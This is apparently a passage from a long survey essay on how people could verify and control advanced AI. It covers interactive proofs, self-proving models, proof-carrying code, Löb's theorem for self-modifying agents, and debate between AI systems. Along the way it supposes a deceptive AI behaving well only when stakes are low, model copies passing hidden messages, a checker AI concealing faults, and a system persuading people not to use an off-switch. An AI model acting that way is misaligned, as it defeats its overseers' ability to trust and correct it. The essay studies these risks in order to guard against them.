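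If K is wrong, the true polynomial would fail the check on h(0) + h(1), so the prover has to send a false one. Two different polynomials of degree d (their highest power is d) agree on at most d values. Unless r is one of those values, the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round. The last claim is about a number the verifier can compute. The chance that a false total goes undetected through all n rounds is at most nd/p. With 100 variables, degree 3 and a prime of about two billion billion, that chance is less than one in a million billion.

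The theorem limits the verifier's work but sets no useful limit on the prover's. In the simplest version, an honest prover must add up all 2ⁿ terms. With 100 variables, a computer that added a billion billion terms a second would need about 40,000 years. A superintelligence might find shortcuts for particular problems, but its computing power would still be limited, and the theorem does not guarantee that shortcuts exist.

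Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum reduced the prover's work in 2008 with doubly-efficient proofs. These cover computations that split into many steps a computer could do at the same time. The verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the input, and *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* reports that the prover does at most a logarithmic factor more work than the computation itself requires. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), supported by the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, proposes these proofs as a route to AI safety.

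A verifier can check still more if it questions two provers who cannot communicate during the questioning. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) compares them to suspects trying to cover up a crime, and reports that a polynomial-time verifier can check exponentially long computations this way. The provers may plan their answers together beforehand, so two copies of the same AI model could serve, if neither learned what the other was asked. Debate between AI systems, covered in a later section, is a related extension of interactive proof.

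All these guarantees assume a verifier that carries out every step exactly. That assumption is reasonable for a short computer program but doubtful for a tired person. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) instead studies a human reviewer who may make mistakes. If the reviewer always overlooks one type of error, repeating the questions does not help, and the problem of shared blind spots returns.

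### Testing a program by its own other answers

In the late 1980s, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan applied similar methods to ordinary software. Their program checker tests whether a program P, which nobody has proved correct, gave the right answer to one question x. The checker may run P on other questions. If P is correct on all questions, the checker almost certainly accepts the answer. If P is wrong about x, the checker almost certainly reports a fault. If P is right about x but wrong about another question, the checker may do either.

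Suppose P's task is to decide whether two graphs, G and H, are isomorphic. If P answers no, the checker plays the hidden-coin game with it, in which the checker scrambles G or H and has P decide whether the result is isomorphic to G. If P answers yes, the checker uses P to match the points of the two graphs. It marks a point in G and tries the same mark on each point of H until P answers that the marked graphs are isomorphic, then moves on to the next point. This produces a complete list of matching points, which the checker can verify without P.

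P can fail this test, unlike a petrol gauge checked only against its own readings. If P is wrong about G and H, it either contradicts the hidden coin about half the time or cannot supply a list of names that works.

Blum and Kannan assumed that P is a fixed program, which gives the same answer to a question whatever anyone asked it earlier. The graph checker would work without this assumption, but many other tests would not. Suppose a program f is supposed to multiply any number by some constant, again using remainders after division by a large prime. Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld tested such programs by choosing random numbers x and y and checking that

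f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y).

A fixed program that nearly always passes this test must give the same results as multiplying by some constant for nearly all numbers. But a source that remembered the questions could pass every time without multiplying anything, by making up any two answers and giving their sum as the third.

A chatbot that remembers a conversation is a source of this second kind. Unlike a human witness, it can be copied, so its makers can largely restore the assumption by putting each question to a separate copy with no memory of the others and fixing in advance the random choices it makes when it writes. They must also prevent the copies from leaving messages for one another.

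Once f has passed the test, its user can get correct answers even for inputs where f is wrong. To find the value for a particular x, the user picks a random r and calculates f(x + r) − f(r). Each input on its own looks like a random number, so the program cannot single out the x that matters for a wrong answer. A deceptive system that behaves well only when the stakes are low could not tell which questions were low-stakes. Few questions outside mathematics can be disguised like this. Nobody knows how to split "Would you let us switch you off?" into several random questions whose answers combine into the answer to the original.

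### Programs that arrive with a proof

Checkers of this kind deal with one answer at a time, but a machine-checked proof can cover everything a program will ever do. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, credit George Necula with proposing proof-carrying code in his 1998 thesis. In this scheme, the user first publishes a safety rule, for example that the program must never write outside its own area of memory. The supplier sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the rule. The user's computer works out from the program's instructions exactly what needs proving, checks that the proof establishes it, and only then runs the program.

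If someone alters the program in transit, the statement that needs proving usually changes and the old proof no longer fits. If the proof still fits, the altered program also obeys the rule. Necula's method also addresses Ken Thompson's compiler trap directly, because the proof is about the machine instructions that will run. A backdoor that broke the rule would make the proof fail even if the source code looked harmless.

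Finding such proofs can be very hard, but checking them is routine. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for the proof language Metamath that has only 300 lines of code and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. They conclude that AI systems should be free to write the program and the proof, but never the checker. People can read 300 lines carefully and write a second checker to compare with the first.

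The method is rare because the proofs take so much work to produce. Engineers have written a complete operating-system kernel, seL4, with a formal proof that it works as specified, but Tegmark and Omohundro describe the effort as "gargantuan". AI systems that are good at finding proofs could greatly reduce this work, and they would not have to be honest, because a false proof would fail the check.

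### Models trained to prove their answers

AI models can also learn to supply certificates for their own answers. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a student who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. The student knows that the model scores 90% on algebra tests, but not whether this answer is right. The paper's "self-proving" model gives an answer and then proves it to a fixed verifier. A soundness guarantee limits the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer to at most s. It holds for every question and every prover, including a hostile one with unlimited computing power that has read the verifier's code. Training improves how often the model succeeds in proving its answers. If it succeeds on a fraction β of questions, at least β − s of its answers are correct.

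They tried this with a very small model, with 6.3 million adjustable numbers, that learned to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 30 and 42 the answer is 6, and the proof is a pair of whole numbers, 3 and −2, for which

3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6.

Since 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6, any number that divides both 30 and 42 must also divide 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. The verifier only has to check this equation and confirm that 6 divides both numbers. No false answer can pass, so the soundness error is zero.

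An ordinary model of this size, trained only to give answers, got 99.8% of them right but proved none. When Amit and colleagues trained it on examples of accepted proofs, it got 98.8% of its answers right and proved 60.3% of them. They then let the model attempt proofs and reinforced the ones the verifier accepted, which raised the share of answers proved to 78.3%. Training on the intermediate steps of the calculation worked best, with 96.0% of answers proved and 98.6% correct.

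Even the weakest of these models was nearly always right, yet a user who accepted only proven answers would have rejected more than a third of its answers, most of them correct. The guarantee requires these rejections, though better training reduces them. A limitation that is harder to overcome is that somebody has to write a verifier for each type of question, and Amit and colleagues trained a separate model for each one. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies trained verifiers, which could cover questions for which nobody can write a test. But a trained verifier is another network whose reliability people have to establish, so it brings back some of the trust that the method was meant to remove.

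### Whether safety is undecidable

Good's purpose requires a certificate for the claim "this system will stay under control". Some computer scientists argue that no method could ever establish this claim. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Henry Rice later proved more broadly that no program can decide, for every program, whether what that program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

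No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever do harm. If one could, it could also decide whether any given harmless program P stops, which Turing showed to be impossible. It would only have to check a new program that runs P and does something harmful as soon as P stops, because that program does harm exactly when P stops. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to a superintelligence in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021). They assume that a superintelligence will contain a program able to run every program that a general-purpose computer can, with input that may be as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would then require simulating that program, which they conclude is impossible in theory and in practice.

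These theorems rule out a method that gives the right verdict on every program. They do not rule out a proof about a particular program, and nobody doubts that a program which counts to 100 and then ends will stop. The user of proof-carrying code never has to judge an arbitrary program, because the user's computer refuses any program that arrives without a valid proof. It will refuse some safe programs as well, and their makers must then rewrite them in a form they can prove things about. The theorems are therefore a serious obstacle for someone who has to judge a finished system of unknown design, and a much smaller one for someone who designs a system from the start so that it can come with a proof. (A proof that a system gives about its own reasoning meets a different limit, which the next section explains.)

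Even if a superintelligence could run any program, people might be able to prove that its container has only one way out without understanding the system inside. An operating system runs whatever programs its users load, yet engineers have proved that the seL4 kernel, when set up correctly, stops those programs from changing memory they have no permission to change. They did not have to predict what the programs would do, because the proof is about seL4. A similar proof about a container would not show that whatever the system sends out through that one channel is harmless, since that depends on how the people who receive it react.

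### Guaranteed safe AI and the problem of specification

Tegmark and Omohundro think that proof is the only path to a controllable superintelligence. They argue that no machine, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. They propose hardware that runs a program only if there is a proof that the program meets agreed requirements. They would start with the systems that protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then move on to the chips that run AI. They argue that nothing less than proof is enough because Gödel's completeness theorem implies that if a safety property has no proof from a set of assumptions, some situation consistent with those assumptions violates it. They add that a sufficiently powerful hostile system may well find the violation. But the theorem does not limit how long a proof may be. The shortest proof that a system is safe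 could be too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one does not show that the system is unsafe.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of methods. Each uses a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a specification, which states exactly which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. The certificate may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

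Dalrymple and colleagues argue persuasively against relying on tests alone. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A self-driving car that covers a million miles safely might stop being safe if other drivers learned to drive more aggressively around it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI today with bridge building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within ten years. A better theory of structures later helped reduce failures to less than 0.4% a decade.

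Harm by an AI system has no agreed definition, unlike the collapse of a bridge. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that harm and causation are hard to formalise, and suggest using several specifications together or learning a range of them. They also list the gap between what people specify and what they intend among the reasons to fear advanced AI. A proof does not close that gap, because it guarantees only what the specification states. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it easy to specify that nobody may enter a computer without valid credentials. They also report that for 15 years the code protecting American nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was "00000000". A lock that opened only for that code would have met their specification, even though the code was easy to guess.

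Some parts of "staying under control" are easier to state. Engineers could specify that a switch must cut the power within a second, and perhaps prove that no output of the system can disable it. But the system might keep people from using the switch by persuading them that nothing was wrong. A specification that ruled this out would need a mathematical distinction between persuasion and honest advice, and philosophers have not managed to draw that distinction even in ordinary language.

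Tegmark and Omohundro want people to write the specifications, with AI helping to make sure nothing is missing. But if the AI deliberately leaves out a requirement, no proof checker will detect the omission. People can check the AI's suggestions, which may be very useful, but they cannot use a proof to check that it has mentioned everything. Good's condition therefore still depends here on the machine being docile.

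A proof about the world is also only as reliable as its model of the world. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel objects that a proof of safety based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. That seems a minor worry, since bridges designed using Newton's physics still stood after Einstein's replaced it. People are much harder to model than steel, and a superintelligence would affect the world largely through them. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend models that allow for more than could really happen. That works for a bridge, where engineers can assume a load far heavier than any it will carry. But if a model allowed people to respond to a message in any way, it would be impossible to prove that any message was safe.

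The system itself is also hard to verify, because a present-day language model is a network of billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. Tegmark and Omohundro consider such networks too messy to verify easily, and expect that the powerful systems people deploy will mostly be something else. Under their plan, a network would learn a task, and an AI would then rewrite what the network had learned as ordinary code with a proof. They admit that a network might be able to do this for itself only once it was as capable as people, when it could already be too late. Alternatively, they suggest, a second AI could extract the knowledge by examining the network's internal workings. Researchers have also used this kind of examination to try to prove things about networks directly. *Neural Interactive Proofs* credits one such attempt with stronger guarantees than the paper's own method, but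 notes that the attempt does not yet work at the scale of the larger models the paper studied.

The best-funded attempt to put these ideas into practice has become less ambitious about controlling advanced AI. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed. The programme originally aimed to show that powerful AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that such AI should operate only through "gatekeepers" that check its outputs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had dropped a planned competition to develop specialised AI for this purpose because general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to mathematical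 tools.

Nora Ammann now directs the programme. *Safeguarded AI*, her revised plan of May 2026, gives another reason for the change: timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She has made cybersecurity the programme's first area of application. This is a sensible choice because the specifications are clearer there and the method already has a track record. In an earlier American military programme, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

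The plan also depends on certificates that are much easier to check than to find. One type, called a Lyapunov function, assigns a number to every state of a machine such as a power-grid controller. If the number falls whenever the machine is away from its intended state, the machine must settle into that state, much as a ball loses height until it rests at the bottom of a bowl. An AI system can search for a suitable function, and a small trusted program can check it. Ammann points out that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to examine with particular care.

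ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page lists eight cybersecurity projects that will share £22 million. Their aims range from protecting the code on Android devices to containing AI agents. The programme ends in 2027. Its containment work may produce proofs about the software around an AI agent. These proofs would hold even if the agent were deceptive, but only for the actions that the specification covers.

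## Why a formal system cannot vouch for itself

Proof-carrying code works because the user checks each proof, starting from axioms the user already accepts. That independent check is missing when the system people want to trust decides which proofs to accept. I. J. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design their successors, so each machine would have to judge whether its successor was safe, and it might try to prove it. Logicians have known since 1931 that a formal system is limited in what it can prove about its own reasoning. In 2013, researchers at MIRI began to study what those limits mean for a machine that rewrites itself.

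### A proof that would reassure nobody

A formal theory is a list of axioms with fixed rules for deriving other statements from them. Examples include Peano arithmetic, which describes the whole numbers, and ZFC, the set theory in which mathematicians can express nearly all their proofs. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Because proofs are strings of symbols, Kurt Gödel could give each one a number, which turned claims about proofs into claims about arithmetic. A theory of arithmetic can therefore express the claim that it is itself consistent.

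Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to any theory that contains enough arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list. If such a theory is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

A proof in a formal theory T that T is consistent would give no reassurance. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, so an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent T can prove its own consistency, so such a proof is evidence against T, and anyone who found one should stop using T. A suspect machine's statement that it is safe, by contrast, may be no evidence either way.

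### Löb's theorem

A consistent theory can still prove false statements, so a machine that acts on proofs in a theory T needs T to be sound, meaning that every statement T proves is true. This sense of soundness is stricter than the one used for interactive proofs, because it allows no false claims.

The obvious way to express this within T is to say, for each statement P, "if P is provable in T, then P". The Open Logic Project's textbook calls this a reflection principle, because it expresses T's ability to "reflect" on what it can derive. Anyone who accepts T's axioms and rules would seem bound to accept every sentence of this form. But in 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that

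if T proves "if P is provable in T, then P", then T proves P.

If a formal system T proves a statement P, it also trivially proves "if T proves P, then P." Löb's theorem shows that T can prove this longer sentence only when it proves P. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) explains that a consistent system can therefore prove its own soundness only for individual statements it can prove, not in general.

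The proof uses a sentence, L, that refers to itself. L states: "If L is provable in T, then P." Gödel's numbering makes it possible to write such a sentence. Suppose that T proves "if P is provable, then P". T can then reason as follows:

1. If L is provable, then T proves what L states, namely "if L is provable, then P".
2. If L is provable, T can also prove that it is, because checking a proof is simple arithmetic.
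3. It follows that if L is provable, P is provable too.
4. If P is provable, then P is true, by the supposition. So if L is provable, P is true.
5. But that is exactly what L states, so T has now proved L.
6. Since L is provable, P is true, and T has proved P.

An article in the review Inference sets out this derivation in symbols and relates it to a paradox that Haskell Curry published in 1942. Curry's sentence is "If this sentence is true, then P", and similar steps seem to prove any P from it, even that the moon is made of cheese. Löb's sentence has "provable" in place of "true", which makes it harmless unless T also includes the assumption that whatever it can prove is true.

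Gödel's second theorem follows when P is the false statement 0 = 1. "If 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" is another way of saying that T is consistent. If T proved this statement, T would also prove that 0 = 1.

### An agent that cannot approve its own copy

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to AI in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A tiling agent is one whose design repeats from each version to the next. They found that an agent that acts only on proofs in T has no general way to approve a successor that also acts on proofs in T.

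*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with a fallback action, which might be to do nothing, and a clever component called the suggester, which the agent does not fully trust. The suggester can propose a different action if it supplies a proof, in a formal system T, that the action's expected utility (the value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities) is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof and uses the fallback if the proof is faulty. The agent therefore contains both a prover and a verifier. Anyone who believes that T is sound can see that the agent will do at least as well as its fallback.

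Suppose the suggester now proposes replacing the agent with a successor that has a better suggester but follows the same rule. To justify the replacement, it would like to argue as follows:

1. The successor will take either its own fallback action or an action with a proof in T that it is at least as good as that fallback.
2. If an action has such a proof, it really is at least as good.
3. The successor will therefore do at least as well as its fallback, which is no worse than the present agent's.

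T can prove the first step from the successor's program, and Fallenstein and Soares assume that it can also prove the comparison between the two fallbacks. The second step is the reflection principle again. By Löb's theorem, T could prove this step for every action the successor might take only if T already proved that each of those actions was at least as good as the fallback. In that case the fallback would be the worst thing the successor could do, so its actions would not need checking.

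The agent's human designers could use the same argument when they decided to build it because they believed, from outside T, that T is sound. The agent cannot repeat their argument, even for a copy of itself with one harmless improvement, because T cannot prove its own consistency. If T were inconsistent, the successor could find a valid proof in favour of any action, however terrible.

### Trust without prediction

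The agent would not need the reflection principle if it knew exactly what its successor would do, because it could then look for a direct proof that those actions were good. But an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. MIRI's *New report* (2015) calls this the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge. The paper it summarizes, Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection*, calls the reasoning an agent must use instead Vingean reflection. This reasoning has to be reliable even if the agent's successors are far more intelligent.

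Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, but they were justified in believing that it was trying to win and reasoning effectively, because they knew how it searched through possible continuations. An agent in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's setting has to reason about its successor in the same way. It can prove statements that begin "whatever action my successor takes", but it cannot check the actions one by one.

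This problem is called Vingean reflection, and the example of Deep Blue makes it look easier than it is. Deep Blue's programmers wrote the search and defined what counted as winning, whereas the makers of a trained network have no such knowledge of its aims.

### The button that never gets pressed

Giving the agent the missing principle as an extra axiom does not work, because Löb's theorem implies that a theory with its own reflection principle as an axiom is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares show what could go wrong in practice with an example they call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. At each moment it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it will be in exactly the same position a moment later. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or find a sound argument that the button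 will still get pressed eventually. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it can wait. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

An agent that uses ordinary ZFC presses the button at once because it cannot prove that its later self's arguments would be sound. Here the obstacle protects the agent from endless delay, so a good solution has to permit harmless rewrites without also permitting that delay. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* describes the same difficulty, where the strongest remedies lead to inconsistency and weaker ones can lead to indefinite procrastination.

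### Remedies that keep to proof

The simplest remedy is a descending series of theories. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be ZFC with the added principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same principle about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, but after seven rewrites it reaches T₀ and can approve no more by this argument. Its designers could start at T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, and a million rewrites might be enough, but each generation would still rely on a weaker theory than the last. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* points out that this poorly suits people who want to build a machine that reasons better than they do, since an agent can prove the soundness only of reasoning strictly weaker than its own.

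Fallenstein and Soares report a more promising construction, an endless series of sound theories in which each theory proves that the next is trustworthy on certain questions. This lets the agent rewrite itself indefinitely. The trust covers only statements that a condition holds at every time, where a computer could check the condition at any given time. "Up to time t, the AI has not destroyed the world" can be such a condition if the environment is computable. The procrastinating agent relied on a different kind of statement, "Somebody will eventually press the button", which does not have the required form. The restriction may be acceptable for many safety purposes, provided that somebody can first define "destroyed the world" precisely.

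A designer can also limit what the successor is free to do. The mathematician Nik Weaver suggests in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) that the second agent could be limited to finding proofs for the first, which would then decide how to act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean preventing it from changing some parts of its program. A commenter on *Seeking collaborators*, a 2024 post by the tiling agents researcher Abram Demski, similarly preferred research that assumes a "fixed meta level", a part of the learning method that never changes while the rest becomes very capable.

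Keeping part of the machine fixed would avoid much of the difficulty, but the machine could never improve that part, and its designers would have to get it right at the start. In line with this approach, Nada Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes that programs which inspect and change themselves should have to supply a proof with each change. She thinks progress in verification and language models makes the idea worth revisiting. Löb's theorem does not rule this out if the system cannot alter the proof checker and people outside the system accept the theory the checker uses.

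### Replacing proof with probability

Other researchers have tried to do without certainty. In 2013 Paul Christiano proposed a system that assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities. Yudkowsky introduced it in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* as a fundamentally new approach to the problem. But according to Fallenstein and Soares, the procrastination paradox affects Christiano's system in almost the same form as it affects the systems based on proof.

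A later theory gives a clearer account of how a reasoner can trust itself. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them, and revises those probabilities as it thinks for longer. The probabilities behave like prices in a market. No trader with a strategy that a computer could carry out efficiently can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such a reasoner, called a logical inductor, trusts its future beliefs roughly in the sense that

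P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) is above 0.95) ≥ 0.95.

So even if it now considers φ unlikely, learning that it will later be more than 95% sure of φ makes it at least 95% sure today.

The exact theorem has to deal with self-referential sentences like Löb's. Let φ be the sentence "My later probability for this sentence will be below 0.5." If the later probability is exactly 0.5, φ is false, so a reasoner that knew this should give φ a very low probability and disagree with its later self. If it knows only that the later probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it gives φ a probability of roughly 0.5. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) calls this "limited-precision access" to the later beliefs. The reasoner defers to its later self as long as it does not know the later probability exactly.

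The guarantee for logical inductors holds only in the long run, and how long that takes is unspecified. It covers beliefs rather than aims, so it gives a logical inductor no particular reason to expect that a successor will share its aims. The evidence that a logical inductor is reliable comes from the theorem, which people proved by studying the method from outside, and not from the inductor's trust in itself.

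*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) extends the study to agents that choose actions by expected utility. It starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In the paper, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The agents use updateless decision theory, which roughly means that they take the action they would have wanted to commit to before they knew what situation they would face. The paper sketches a proof that, under certain assumptions, such an agent never prefers modifying itself to leaving itself unchanged, even though it cannot predict its own later actions.

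The paper acknowledges that its assumptions are strong. Each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation and cannot force further modifications. The agent must also estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew that choice. The paper compares this to a chess player who knows how good her next move will be before she knows what it is, and concedes that the assumption almost violates the Vingean principle. It expresses hope that a version of logical induction will allow weaker assumptions, but a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, which makes them a poor basis for deciding what to commit to in advance. The paper says that results of this kind are still far from offering significant practical advice.

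Even a complete theory of this kind would show only that an agent's design is stable. A deceptive system that preserved its aims would be stable too. People would still need to establish that the first agent had the right aims, and the theory could then help show that later agents would keep them.

### How much the obstacle matters

Löb's theorem limits what a theory T can prove about its own proofs, but an outside verifier can use a stronger theory. For example, ZFC with an added axiom that a certain very large infinite set exists proves that ZFC is consistent. Proving the stronger theory consistent requires further assumptions, so the regress does not end. This is a small worry compared with the others in AI safety, just as engineers do not worry that a proof about an operating system will fail because mathematics is inconsistent.

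T can also prove many specific facts about a successor, such as which area of memory its program can write to, without assuming that everything T proves is true. The obstacle arises when the only reason to expect the successor to behave well is that it will reason correctly. This is likely to be the case once the successor reasons better than anyone else.

Some people think the limits on self-verification have little to do with trained networks, and they are right that a language model does not meet the theorems' assumptions. *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI*, a set of personal research notes, argues that a large language model is not a formal theory and that its consistency is not well defined. A chatbot may contradict itself in one conversation without then asserting that 0 = 1. The notes accept that the obstacle constrains proof-based methods, and give it as one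 reason why current alignment research does not rely on a system's proofs about itself.

Fallenstein and Soares conceded in 2014 that agents which reason about the world purely by formal logic are unrealistic, but argued that a self-improving machine would still probably use formal logic when it wanted very high confidence in some property of its successor's program. They added that the procrastinating agent reasons without mentioning axioms and needs only enough trust in its own later reasoning. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* notes that Löb's theorem can also hold when "provable" is replaced by "known", if certain conditions are met. A reasoner that met similar conditions for belief, and was certain that all its beliefs were true, would end up believing everything.

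The reply is convincing about the kind of mistake a self-improving reasoner has to avoid, but it does not show that present systems are likely to make it. A system that is only fairly sure of its own reasoning avoids the contradiction, but its small doubts add up over many rewrites. If, for illustration, each rewrite independently had a 99.9% chance of preserving the system's aims, those aims would have about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand rewrites. A proof accepted from outside could cover all thousand at once. But programs that rewrite their own code today generally choose between versions by testing them, and a test score is evidence about later rewrites only if the test requires the same abilities and aims as those rewrites.

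## Having AI systems check and argue against one another

If a machine cannot prove that its own reasoning is sound, a second machine could look for mistakes in it. A system of equal ability might find mistakes that people miss and present them in a form people can check. Someone who could not find the fault in a million lines of code may still be able to confirm it when shown the faulty line and an input that makes the program fail. People would not have to trust the second system, just as they need not trust whoever supplies a certificate. But a misaligned system might find a fault and not report it, so it needs an incentive to report what it finds.

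### A contest before a weaker judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed to supply that reason by making the two systems opponents. Both systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One side's gain is the other's loss. Developers would train a model by having it debate itself, much as the program AlphaZero learned Go by playing itself, and the trained model could later answer questions without a debate.

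Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this line of argument, not a full list of each place's merits. If both sides always choose their best reply, that one line is evidence of how the others would have gone, just as one game between two strong Go players is evidence of which is better.

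This works only if, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They present this as a claim to test by experiment, but they also prove what a judge could achieve if both sides played perfectly. Without an opponent, a polynomial-time judge can settle only claims that come with a certificate it can check. Now let Alice make a statement x, let Bob reply with y, and let the judge apply a quick test H to the question q and both statements. Alice can be sure of winning exactly when

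there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = yes.

Each further turn in a debate adds another "there is" or "for every", which lets the judge settle harder questions. With a polynomial number of turns and perfect play, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the same class that interactive proofs cover. The sumcheck method used in interactive proofs first turns the question into polynomials, but a debate can keep the question in its original terms, so its last step can be something that only a person can judge.

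Counting prime numbers shows how a debate narrows a long claim to one step. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16. There are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13.

1. Alice must split her total, and says there are four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the three.
2. She says there are two from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16. Bob disputes the two.
3. She says there is one prime among 9 and 10, and one among 11 and 12. Bob disputes the first.
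4. She says that 9 is prime and 10 is not. Bob disputes 9, and the judge finds that 9 = 3 × 3.

The judge has only added small numbers and checked whether one number is prime. Alice could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but if a total is wrong, at least one of its two parts must be wrong too. If her first claim had been true, Bob would have had to dispute a true statement in every round and would have lost at the end. Each round halves the range, so sixty rounds would be enough for a count up to a billion billion.

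In their own small experiment, Irving and colleagues had an image classifier judge handwritten digits from only a few pixels of each. With six pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When two agents competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal, its accuracy rose to 88.9%. The agents could reveal misleading pixels but could not falsify any.

Debate needs evidence that neither side can fake. Irving and colleagues remark that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden. A judge likewise cannot observe in advance whether a machine will stay docile once nobody can switch it off. The debaters would have to connect their claims about this to something the judge can examine now, such as a record of the machine's training or a measurement of its network.

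### A flaw that neither side can find

Bob could win the argument about primes only because he knew the true count for every range. For very large ranges, no known method could compute it in a reasonable time. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power, which real systems do not have.

In 2020, the researchers Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called the resulting weakness the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into steps so hard that an honest opponent cannot find the false one, even if both know there is one. Suppose Alice claims that a thousand-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the numbers up to its square root into a hundred ranges and argues, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob knows she is wrong, because quick tests can tell whether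 a number is prime without finding its factors. One of her hundred statements must therefore be false, but neither of them knows which, and Bob would have to find a factor to tell.

The judge could settle this case by running the quick test. In a harder debate, the judge may be unable to follow either Alice's argument or Bob's reason for knowing it is wrong. If the judge decides for Alice whenever Bob cannot name the false step, she can win with false arguments. If the judge accepts Bob's word that there is a flaw somewhere, Bob can defeat any long argument, including an honest one. This problem arose without prompting in Barnes's experiments.

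*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the need for an honest side with unlimited computing power. In its protocols, the honest debater can always win with a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. The protocols also cover AI systems that make random choices, which the 2018 method for checking a long simulation did not. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For a large change to a piece of software, that would mean explaining how and why every part works and answering any plausible objection. Many questions may have no argument short enough to write out.

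Prover-estimator debate makes it possible again to check a long argument by following one short path through it. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, now only gives each smaller claim a probability instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then pick one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

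In the example of the hundred ranges, Bob could give each of Alice's statements a 99% chance of being true. He would then expect one of the hundred to be false, so her conclusion does not follow. To win, Alice would have to name a range where 99% is clearly wrong, and she can't, because she does not know where the factor is either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice cannot tell from the truth, using not much more computation than she does. An honest estimator therefore wins on average against a dishonest prover.

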